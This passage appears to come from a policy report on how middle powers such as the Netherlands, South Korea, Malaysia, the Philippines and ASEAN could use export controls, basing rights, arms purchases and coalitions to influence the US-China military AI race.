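High-bandwidth memory supplies data to AI processors fast enough to keep them working, so a South Korean embargo on it would hurt American chip designers within months. South Korea has less left to withhold from China because the United States extended its export controls to this memory, including memory made in South Korea, in December 2024.

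Armed forces would be the last to run short in any of these cases, because any government would supply them first. If they used, for illustration, 2% of a country's advanced chips, an embargo that halved the country's supply would still leave 25 times what they need. The companies that train AI models would suffer much more, so the main military effect would be weaker models some years later.

Such leverage also tends to shrink once a government uses it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of the materials themselves. The restrictions had not stopped South Korean chip production by the time Japan lifted them in 2023.

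Minerals are the weakest source of leverage in the table. Most nickel goes into stainless steel and batteries, so even a complete Indonesian export ban would barely affect military AI. Chinese companies also own about three quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity. China has stronger leverage through rare earths, which are needed for motors, sensors and guided weapons, and it refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. After China restricted exports in 2025, the United States suspended some technology restrictions as part of a truce that October. China could use rare earths this way because it dominated both mining and refining and its economy could absorb American retaliation, but no Southeast Asian state is in that position.

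### Dutch controls on chipmaking machines

ASML's machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light but can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints the finest layers in several passes.

ASML had a Dutch licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer when the first Trump administration began trying to stop the sale. Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020) reported in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* that the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister. The Netherlands then let the licence lapse in 2019, and China has never legally imported an EUV machine.

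Controls on DUV machines followed. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington on chip equipment, and about six weeks later the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced a licensing rule, which took effect that September. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) quotes her giving "national security grounds" as the reason. Existing licences still allowed ASML to ship some machines until January 2024, but after American officials asked, it cancelled some of those shipments before Dutch law required it to, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*.

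The Netherlands widened the rule in September 2024 to cover more of ASML's chipmaking machines. The United States already controlled exports of these machines, so ASML had been applying to Washington for permission. The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines* explained that ASML could now apply to the Dutch authorities instead. By adopting the American restriction, the Netherlands took back the decision on each licence. It extended the rule to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

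American pressure drove the timing of these decisions and much of their content. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", but that the two countries were "aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). Dutch ministers had their own security reasons for the controls, including the possibility that China's armed forces would use chips made with the machines. Without American pressure, the Netherlands would probably have adopted some controls, but later and on fewer machines.

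The dispute over the MATCH Act, an American bill, shows the limits of Dutch agreement with US export controls. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the bill would push allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions, and would stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current trade minister, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) gives an estimate of up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

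The Dutch government has tried cooperation as well as protest. On a trip to Washington in June, Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill and signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains to reduce dependence on China. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, explains that the cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner whose existing controls were enough. If the bill passes anyway, the government plans both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report cited by Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

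On 8 December, House Republicans published the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said Congress had softened the act but it would still bar American technology from several important tools that companies can currently sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). This matters a great deal to ASML because its machines contain American parts. Dutch lobbying may have helped to soften the act, but nobody has shown that it did.

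The Dutch government was also leading diplomacy on military AI during these years. It hosted the first REAIM summit in February 2023, after the understanding with Washington and before the announcement of its licensing rule. It was therefore asking for rules on military AI while it had something the United States badly wanted. There is no public sign that it linked the two, either then or in 2026, when the United States refused to endorse the A Coruña text and the Dutch government used its bargaining power to protect ASML's sales.

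### Malaysia's rules on AI chips

Malaysia's position is weaker because its data centres run on American chips. They have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that they made up 43.9% of the investment the government approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. It also cites an industry estimate that about half the country's data centre capacity serves Chinese customers. A Chinese company that cannot legally import the best chips can rent time on them in Malaysia.

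American officials worry that some of the chips are also sent on to China. In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. By early July the Trump administration was reportedly drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or re-export American AI chips. It still does not require a licence to import them, and data centres need not tell the government who uses them.

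American pressure seems to have been the main cause. Malaysia has little reason of its own to stop AI chips from reaching China, its largest trading partner, but a strong reason to keep Nvidia's deliveries coming. The July rule was a fairly easy way to show good faith, since it did not affect the Chinese tenants who bring in much of the revenue.

The pressure increased sharply in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. They are also investigating whether Megaspeed helped to evade export controls, which the company denies. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation. Three days later his ministry said it had cleared nobody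 and was checking whether chips had left the country. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled by then.

Washington then began requiring export licences for the most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and restricted sales to overseas data centres where Chinese companies train AI models. Johari said that data centres should comply, and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had explained the requirements. He added that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports. Two weeks later he asked the United States for the importers' names because Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rules, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

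Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that the country would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. Anwar says in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) that Malaysia has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its chip industry.

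Malaysia could in theory expel the Chinese tenants of its data centres, but it would lose about half of a booming industry and anger Beijing. It could also refuse American rules, but that would probably end the supply of chips that the whole industry needs. Neither threat is believable, so Malaysia has bargained over the details of American policy without asking either power for anything on military AI.

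### Helping one side or restraining both

The Dutch controls have changed what a great power can build, which no summit or resolution on military AI has done. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories make advanced chips more slowly and expensively, which limits the computing power available to Chinese companies and, indirectly, to the PLA. This is a success by the fourth test of influence, and the Netherlands had a real choice about at least part of it, but the controls slowed China at the request of its rival, the United States.

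Whether that slows the race as a whole is uncertain. In Richardson's equations, weakening one side reduces arms on both sides, but American policy does not seem to follow that pattern. Hegseth's strategy is to extend a lead quickly before rivals catch up. In China, the controls have increased grievance and given the government a reason to pay for substitutes. By 2025 Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet made a working chip. If they succeed, the Netherlands will lose most of its leverage over China, and China will have a supply chain that no outsider can interrupt.

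To restrain both powers, suppliers would have to make the same demand of each and be ready to withhold something from each. For example, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could tell both governments that future supplies depended on a rule for autonomous weapons. All three countries support the REAIM summits, so they already agree on much of the substance. But they are American allies and belong to Pax Silica, through which they coordinate supply chains with the United States to avoid dependence on China. No comparable group exists for making demands of both powers.

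ASML relies on American parts and research, including light sources from a factory in San Diego, so the United States could hurt ASML as quickly as ASML could hurt it. ASML also could not easily target American military AI alone, because most of the processors used for military AI come from factories in Taiwan that supply everyone else too.

### Bases and overflight

Countries that host bases have more direct leverage over military operations than chip suppliers do. Cheap drones usually have short ranges, so an armed force that wants to use thousands of them near Taiwan or the South China Sea needs somewhere close to launch and repair them. The Philippines has opened nine sites to American forces, and American plans for large uncrewed forces therefore make its territory more valuable to Washington.

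The 2014 agreement that governs American use of Philippine military sites already forbids the United States from storing nuclear weapons there. A similar clause could ban weapons that choose human targets by themselves, or require that a person approve each attack launched from Philippine soil. Britain obtained a broader promise in 1951, when Harry Truman and Clement Attlee agreed that the emergency use of American bomber bases in Britain would be a joint decision.

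Such promises are hard to enforce. Since 1960 the United States has been supposed to consult Japan before making major changes to the weapons at its Japanese bases or launching combat operations from them. It has never formally requested a consultation, although its forces used the bases heavily during the Vietnam War. The host would find a software update harder to notice than a bomber. It could ask for records of who authorised each flight, but it would mostly depend on the visiting force to provide them.

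A host can also refuse altogether, though in two cases this made an American operation harder without preventing it. In 1986 France and Spain would not let American bombers cross their territory to attack Libya, so the bombers flew more than 1,000 extra miles each way. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. The United States gave up its planned northern front but still invaded within three weeks.

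The Philippines has bargained over American military access, but not to influence military AI. In February 2020 President Rodrigo Duterte announced that he would end the agreement that lets American troops visit, after Washington cancelled the visa of one of his allies. He suspended the decision several times, fully restored the agreement in July 2021, and later said this was in return for American vaccines. The current government wants American forces as protection from China, so bargaining over how they use AI would risk the country's own security.

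Hosting a great power's weapons can also expose a country to economic retaliation. After South Korea accepted an American missile defence battery in 2016, China restricted tourism and Korean businesses, and the number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell by almost half the following year.

Almost all of this leverage works against the United States, because China has few foreign bases. The main exception in Southeast Asia is Cambodia, where China paid to expand the Ream naval base. Cambodia could demand advance notice of uncrewed vessels there, but it depends on China for money and weapons. If the only countries setting conditions were those that host American bases, Washington would see the conditions as a handicap in its competition with Beijing.

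### Arms purchases

A state that buys arms can make demands of a supplier that it could not make through diplomacy. A defence ministry might refuse to buy drones that do not record their targeting decisions, or that keep attacking after losing contact with their operators. If several buyers ask for the same feature, the manufacturer may find it cheaper to include it in every drone than to make two versions. The armed forces of the manufacturer's own country could then get the feature without any diplomatic negotiation.

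Arms purchases would give buyers the most influence over products made largely for export. The Pentagon's latest yearly request for drones and autonomy is more than most Southeast Asian governments could offer in decades, so American companies will design their main systems for the Pentagon. China's state-owned manufacturers likewise design mainly for the PLA. Buyers have a better chance of influencing South Korean or Turkish companies, which depend more on foreign sales, but neither country is one of the great powers in the race.

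Buying arms from one great power can also bring punishment from another. When Turkey received Russian air defence missiles in 2019, the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme, for which Turkish companies were making parts. Indonesia signed a contract for Russian fighter jets in 2018 but never received them, partly because of the threat of American sanctions.

Countries would have more influence over arms suppliers as a group than as individual buyers. ASEAN's defence ministers could publish a common list of safety requirements and leave each member free to choose its own supplier. This would be easier than buying together, because members would not have to agree on which great power to buy from. They would still have to turn down weapons that did not meet the requirements, including cheap or free ones.

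### Hedging as a bargaining tool

Hedging between the great powers gives a government bargaining power. If it could plausibly buy from or host either one, it can ask each to improve on the other's offer. Suppose Washington offers a navy ten patrol drones. If the navy can credibly say that Beijing has offered fifteen on easier terms, Washington may raise its offer, add training or drop an unwelcome condition. This works only while both options remain open, so the country loses leverage if it comes to depend on one side's software. Hedging may also backfire if either power decides to punish it.

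The same method can make a race worse, because each new offer puts more equipment into the region and gives the rival a reason to respond. In 1955 Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt, after failing to get the weapons he wanted from the West, bought Soviet arms through Czechoslovakia. Washington then offered to help pay for a dam at Aswan, partly to limit Soviet influence, and Moscow took over the project after Washington withdrew. Nasser got both the weapons and the dam, but Israel responded to the arms deal by buying French jets, and the two countries were at war by October 1956.

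Malaysia's data centre policy is a milder form of hedging. It accepts American rules for American companies while staying open to Chinese companies. So far this has mainly helped Malaysia keep both groups of investors, and it has not exempted the country from the new licence requirement.

Governments could in principle ask the rivals to compete on safety as well as price. A state might offer port visits or a contract to whichever power agreed to give notice of drone operations and have a human approve each attack. This would use the state's hedging between the powers to encourage restraint, but a state that wants the drones will be tempted to take the larger offer.

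### Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that the old international order had broken down and that middle powers should work together. He said that countries negotiating alone with a dominant power "negotiate from weakness" and end up competing to be the most accommodating. He proposed different coalitions for different issues. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the companies that run the largest data centres.

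Carney spoke more about trade, minerals and technology than about weapons. Other proposals go further. Under the 2025 plan for middle powers to prevent superintelligence, members would accept limits themselves, restrict trade in AI inputs with states that stayed out, and increase the pressure as more states joined. Some researchers propose that middle powers pool money and computing power to build their own advanced model, much as European countries pooled resources to build Airbus aircraft. This would make them less dependent and therefore freer to refuse a great power's terms. It would also add another serious AI developer, which usually makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

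Any coalition that withholds supplies has a free-rider problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five suppliers loses 2 by restricting its own sales and gains 1 for every supplier that restricts, including itself. If all five restrict, each gains a net 3. But a supplier that keeps selling while the other four restrict gains 4, so each has a reason to let the others restrict. A supplier that restricts alone loses a net 1.

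One solution is an agreement that takes effect only when all five suppliers have joined. Then a supplier that stays out gains nothing, and one that joins gains 3 units. But this gives every supplier a veto, and a great power could break the coalition by making membership just over 3 units worse for the most vulnerable member. This risk is smaller when a coalition needs few members. A coalition on chipmaking equipment needs only two or three governments, whereas one on nickel or drone purchases would need many more.

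Retaliation is the more serious difficulty. Four days after Carney's speech, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China, and Carney replied that Canada had no plans for a free trade agreement with China. China also retaliated after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025. It blocked exports of the company's chips, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. A coalition that made demands of both powers could face retaliation from both at once.

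Supporters can reply that retaliation works best against countries that stand alone. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, but dropped the threat within days, after the EU had prepared to respond jointly and stock markets had fallen. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has criticised the MATCH Act. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) notes that the act could also affect the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, so the Netherlands and Japan have a common interest in resisting it.

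These examples show middle powers joining to protect their own territory or trade. Governments would find it harder to persuade voters to accept tariffs in order to limit another country's weapons. A coalition would have a better chance if it asked for little, such as advance notice of tests with armed autonomous vessels, because neither great power would gain much by punishing five suppliers to avoid giving it. The coalition could also offer rewards instead of threats. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could give faster export licences to civilian buyers in any country that published its rules for testing military AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily call that an attack.

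## Divisions, dependence and arms buying among smaller states

A coalition of smaller states can bargain with a great power only if its members want roughly the same thing and still want it under pressure. ASEAN's members have different defence partners, and any one of them can block a common position. Most know little about military AI and buy their advanced weapons abroad. Several smaller states, inside and outside ASEAN, are also building up their own military AI, which makes it harder for them to ask others for restraint.

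### Defence ties and informed opinion

The Lowy Institute's *Southeast Asia's evolving defence partnerships* compares the region's ties with ten outside partners by counting defence agreements, official dialogues and joint exercises between 2017 and 2024. The United States ranks first and China eighth. Australia's defence department paid for the research. The count gives minor and major drills equal weight, but adjusting for quality would probably widen the gap between the two countries, because American exercises increasingly involve combat training while Chinese ones mostly cover disaster relief, piracy and terrorism. One Malaysian naval official said that exercising with the Chinese had made his side trust them less.

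Opinion is much more evenly divided. For *The State of Southeast Asia*, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,008 people online in January and February 2026 for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute. The respondents work in government, research, business, the media, campaign groups and international organisations, so the results do not measure public opinion or government policy. In one question, respondents chose which power ASEAN should side with if it "were forced to align itself with one of the strategic rivals", and they could not answer "neither".

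| Country | Defence ties with the United States | Defence ties with China | Chose China, 2025 | Chose China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Treaty ally, with nine sites open to American forces | Frequent confrontations at sea | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| Vietnam | Talks between individual services, but few exercises | A mostly symbolic agreement | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Cambodia | Reduced since the 2010s | Its top defence partner | 43.0% | 39.0% |
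| Singapore | Its top exercise partner, with an agreement on sharing secrets | Counter-terrorism drills | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Thailand | Treaty ally, 49 joint exercises in 2023–24 | Its largest arms supplier | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| Malaysia | 39 joint exercises, though Australia is its top partner | Ministerial talks agreed in 2025 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Indonesia | More than 50 joint exercises in 2023–24 | Army staff talks and disaster-relief drills | 72.2% | 80.1% |

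Across all eleven members, China won by 52% to 48%, after narrowly losing the year before. The average gives each country equal weight and includes Timor-Leste for the first time, without which China's share would have been 51.4%. Singapore accounted for about half of the net swing since 2025.

In Cambodia and Singapore, opinion and defence ties favour different powers. Cambodia's armed forces work most closely with China, but 61% of Cambodian respondents chose the United States. Singapore's forces train most with the Americans, but two thirds of its respondents chose China. *When Singapore starts to worry about Washington* attributes the Singaporean result to discomfort that the United States has become less predictable on trade and international rules, rather than to a turn against it. Defence ties are probably a better guide than the survey to what a government would block, because equipment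 and training change more slowly than opinion.

The Lowy researchers worry that the region could split into maritime states with deep ties to the United States and its allies, and mainland states without such ties. Of the 51 regular defence dialogues that outside partners have set up in the region since 2017, more than 80% were with maritime countries or Vietnam.

On military AI, however, ASEAN's members do not divide neatly by patron. The Philippines is a US ally but wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposes. The Philippines and Singapore, which perhaps have the closest US defence ties in ASEAN, are the only members that endorsed the A Coruña text, which the United States did not endorse. A patron is more likely to influence members' positions when a text names it or would require it to give something up, and ASEAN has not yet tried to adopt such a text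 on AI.

### How one member can stop a common position

ASEAN tried to adopt such a text on the South China Sea in July 2012, three months after Chinese and Philippine ships began a standoff at Scarborough Shoal. Cambodia chaired the foreign ministers' meeting in Phnom Penh. The Philippines wanted the joint communiqué to mention China's intrusion at the shoal, but Cambodia replied that any mention would mean taking sides, according to USNI News (2012). The other nine members then worked out a compromise. Cambodia rejected that too, a senior Thai official said in TODAY's *ASEAN fails to reach consensus* (2012). For the first time in 45 years, the ministers issued no communiqué, which also delayed announcing their decisions on unrelated subjects.

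Many people blamed China. CSIS's *China Reveals Its Hand on ASEAN in Phnom Penh* argues that Beijing seems to have used its economic power to press Cambodia, and cites leaks suggesting that Cambodia had shared drafts. RSIS (2015) doubts that the meeting would have ended differently under another chair, and describes Cambodia as a small, poor country that would rather stay out of such disputes. However hard China pushed, ASEAN was vulnerable because nine governments could not outvote one, so an outside power could stop the text by persuading a single member.

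The consensus rule is demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ASEAN's eleven members independently has a 90% chance of accepting a text. All eleven would accept it only 31% of the time, whereas it would pass 98% of the time if only eight votes were needed. If a patron lowered one member's chance to 50%, the chance of consensus would fall to 17%. Real governments bargain and copy one another, so consensus is easier to reach than this suggests, but often only on a weaker text.

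ASEAN recovered this way in 2012. According to The Asia Foundation, it released a brief statement on the South China Sea within days, after Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, toured the region's capitals. The statement endorsed self-restraint and international law but left out Scarborough Shoal.

China needs no help from an ASEAN member in the talks on a code of conduct for the South China Sea, because it is one of the negotiators. The talks began in 2005, and in 2023 the two sides agreed to finish by 2026. The Philippines, as chair, arranged meetings at least monthly, and China and Malaysia led at least ten major rounds during the year, but the two sides still missed the deadline. Negotiators have provisionally agreed on about 80% of the paragraphs, according to AsiaOne's *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.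 They have not agreed on which waters the code will cover, what sensitive terms mean or whether the code will be binding.

The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, called this "substantial completion", according to *No South China Sea code under PH's ASEAN chairship* (Galaura, 2026). The phrase is generous, since a code that is not legally binding and does not define the waters it covers would restrain very little. *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* (Cepeda, 2026) also lists legal force and geographical scope among the most contentious issues. ASEAN now expects to finish negotiations in 2027, under Singapore's chairmanship, according to CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude* (2026).

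The diplomats who spoke to the Associated Press did not say which governments were holding out on which points, so Chinese objections alone could explain the delay. That makes it weaker evidence of division within ASEAN than the 2012 failure. But negotiators have already spent 21 years on a code for crewed ships, and any regional rules for uncrewed vessels would raise the same questions. Negotiators would have to decide where the rules applied, which vessels counted as autonomous and whether anyone could enforce the rules.

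### Expertise and foreign suppliers

Most Southeast Asian governments seem to have few officials who understand military AI, though none publishes a count. ASEAN's defence ministers made training a large part of their 2025 statement. Malaysia and Cambodia planned to explore "capacity building" for AI in defence when Malaysia's defence minister visited Phnom Penh in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Cambodia, Malaysia pledge deeper defense, AI cooperation* (2026). Singapore is the main exception. Its defence ministry has its own engineers and laboratories, and CNA reported that the country was due to host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise in July.

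One diplomat in a small foreign ministry may cover nuclear weapons, landmines, cyber security and AI. That diplomat can support a resolution others wrote but will struggle to propose technical wording or notice what a great power's amendment would remove.

A lack of expertise also leaves buyers dependent on what suppliers tell them. For example, a patrol drone whose software learned to recognise vessels mostly from pictures taken in European waters might mistake a wooden fishing boat with long outriggers for something else. A navy that bought the drone would need its own pictures and testers to find the fault, and probably the manufacturer's help to fix it. ASEAN's members could share the cost of collecting such pictures, since their fishing fleets look fairly similar and the pictures need not be secret.

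Aman, Roslam and Krishnan, in *Emerging Military Technologies in the U.S.–China Rivalry*, conclude that limited technical capacity and reliance on outside suppliers leave most ASEAN states with fewer policy choices. They worked from policy documents, so their study is better evidence of how officials and analysts describe this dependence than of how deep it is. Arms-transfer data are more concrete. The table uses figures from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a SIPRI fact sheet by George, Djokic and colleagues (2026).

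| Importer | Main suppliers of major arms, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | Italy 40%, United States 16%, France 14% |
| Philippines | South Korea 42%, Israel 20%, United States 15% |
| Singapore | Germany 40%, United States 33%, Israel 12% |
| Thailand | China 49%, United States 15%, Israel 9.2% |
| Australia | United States 85%, Spain 6.5%, Germany 4.0% |
| South Korea | United States 93%, United Kingdom 3.5%, Israel 1.8% |

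Vietnam and Malaysia are not among the 40 largest importers, so the fact sheet gives no breakdown for them. Of the four Southeast Asian countries in the table, only Thailand gets close to half of its major arms from one of the two great powers. The others buy mostly from middle powers. Australia and South Korea have more money and expertise but depend far more on the United States for arms, so richer states are not necessarily freer to criticise Washington.

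These figures are limited as a guide to military AI because SIPRI measures deliveries of major arms, such as ships, aircraft and missiles, without showing who wrote the software or made the chips inside them. A German submarine or a South Korean frigate may contain American parts that need American permission to export. An AI system also ties its buyer to the supplier more closely than a gun does, because it needs frequent updates and the supplier could weaken it by stopping them.

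Governments are trying to reduce this dependence by making more weapons at home. Army Technology's *ASEAN’s evolving defence industries* (2026) identifies local production of foreign designs as the key to that effort. A local factory creates jobs and makes repairs easier, but the design's owner usually still controls the software.

### The smaller states' own programmes

Southeast Asian states are spending more on weapons even though their arms imports have fallen. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam together raised yearly spending on military procurement and research by $2.7 billion between 2022 and 2024, according to Asia Media Centre's *OTR* (2025), which draws on Lowy data. George and colleagues found that the region's arms imports were 30% lower in 2021–25 than in the previous five years. Both can be true because procurement budgets include domestic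 production and weapons that have not yet arrived.

Singapore has the most advanced military AI programme in ASEAN. In 2022 it created a fourth branch of its armed forces, the Digital and Intelligence Service, for cyber defence and data analysis. Since early 2025 its navy has patrolled the busy Singapore Strait with uncrewed boats that use software to steer around other ships. Its defence laboratories work with Mistral, a French AI company, on language models for planning missions, so Singapore does not rely only on American suppliers.

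Indonesia has bought drones from several countries. It flies Chinese CH-4s, ordered twelve Turkish Ankas in 2023, and in 2025 agreed with the Turkish company Baykar to make larger numbers of armed drones in Indonesia. Remote pilots control most of what these aircraft do, so the drones are only a modest step towards military AI. Vietnam has relied more on Viettel, a telecommunications company owned by its defence ministry, which makes reconnaissance drones and has displayed loitering munitions.

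South Korea has a stronger reason to automate than any of these countries. Its low birth rate is shrinking the pool of conscripts while North Korea keeps an army of more than a million. South Korea tested robotic sentry guns on the border in 2010 and set up a drone command in 2023. It plans to combine crewed and uncrewed units across its forces.

Australia is developing larger systems. The Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet, built by Boeing in Australia, that flies alongside crewed fighters. In December 2025 it destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. In September 2025 Australia signed an A$1.7 billion contract for Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine made by the Australian arm of Anduril, an American company.

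Australia does some of its military AI work through AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States, which is best known for a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. At a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries' drones and ground vehicles worked as a group to find and track military targets. The countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in flight. They have since worked on shared software for aircraft that hunt submarines.

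Beijing has good reason to treat an Australian drone that runs a shared AI model as an extension of the American programme. In the three-state model of an arms race, this kind of build-up is the most likely to make a great power respond.

### Asking for restraint while arming

A government that buys autonomous weapons looks hypocritical when it asks others not to. South Korea is the most awkward example. At the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, it asked the world to use military technology responsibly. A month later, North Korea accused it of flying drones over Pyongyang. South Korean prosecutors have since charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, with ordering such flights to provoke the North. The drones reportedly carried leaflets, and sending them was a human decision, but the government had allegedly used uncrewed aircraft to raise the risk of war.

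Whether a government has autonomous weapons also affects the rules it asks for. In 2018, Australia and South Korea were among the few states that opposed opening treaty talks on these weapons. They have since supported UN resolutions on the subject, but those resolutions would not stop either country from developing the systems it wants.

Governments that use military AI can reply that this gives them more standing to write the rules. Their officers know which rules are practical, and the rules would restrain their own forces. A state with no drones gives up nothing when it proposes a ban on them, so a great power can more easily dismiss the proposal. Most members of the nuclear ban treaty have this problem because they never had nuclear weapons. Australia could promote an early code for encounters at sea partly because its own ships would have to follow it. Singapore can now speak from experience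 about how an uncrewed patrol boat should operate in a crowded strait.

The reply works only when a government accepts the rule for itself first. Canada, for example, destroyed the last of its antipersonnel mines before the treaty banning them opened for signature. Australia could publish how a human authorises the Ghost Bat to fire, then ask Washington and Beijing to do the same. It could not credibly ask them to give up uncrewed fighters while keeping the Ghost Bat.

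### What the European Union has done

The European Union has many of ASEAN's problems, despite having far more money and legal power. Its members must usually agree unanimously on foreign and defence policy. They also depend on American weapons. George and colleagues found that European members of NATO, most of which belong to the EU, got 58% of their arms imports from the United States in 2021–25. The EU's main AI law, adopted in 2024, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

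The EU has nevertheless set one binding limit on its own spending. The European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion for 2021–27, may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control over the choice of targets. Members can still develop such weapons with national money, and the rule does not restrain the United States or China. But it gives companies that want European grants a reason to design for human control, and the EU could adopt it without waiting for governments to agree on a worldwide ban.

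ASEAN has no comparable fund, but its defence ministers promised in 2025 to conduct joint research on AI. They could attach the same condition to any shared project. Every member would have to agree, but none would have to give up a weapon it already owned.

### When disunity helps

ASEAN's divisions may also be useful. ASEAN includes both the Philippines and Cambodia and could hardly become an alliance against either great power, so both powers are willing to attend its meetings, whereas China would not join a security forum run by AUKUS. On this view, a more united ASEAN might write firmer texts on military AI but lose the participation of one of the two powers it wants to influence.

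The argument explains attendance well, but it equates disunity with neutrality. China and the United States each need to know that ASEAN will not side with the other, but they do not need its members to disagree about everything else. In the ISEAS survey, 55.2% of respondents wanted ASEAN to resist pressure from both powers by becoming more resilient and united, and only 6.3% thought it had to choose between them. A united ASEAN could make the same request of both without joining either side.

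Survey respondents' most common worry about ASEAN, chosen by 34.7%, was that it is slow and ineffective, according to Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*. They still had slightly more confidence in ASEAN to uphold international rules than in the United States or any other power.

ASEAN members that agree can sometimes act without the rest. In 2004 Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore began coordinated patrols against piracy in the Strait of Malacca, and Thailand joined in 2008. Their navies could agree on lights and radio procedures for their uncrewed boats without the other seven members' permission. Those rules would not bind either great power, but both send warships through the strait and would have a practical reason to learn them.
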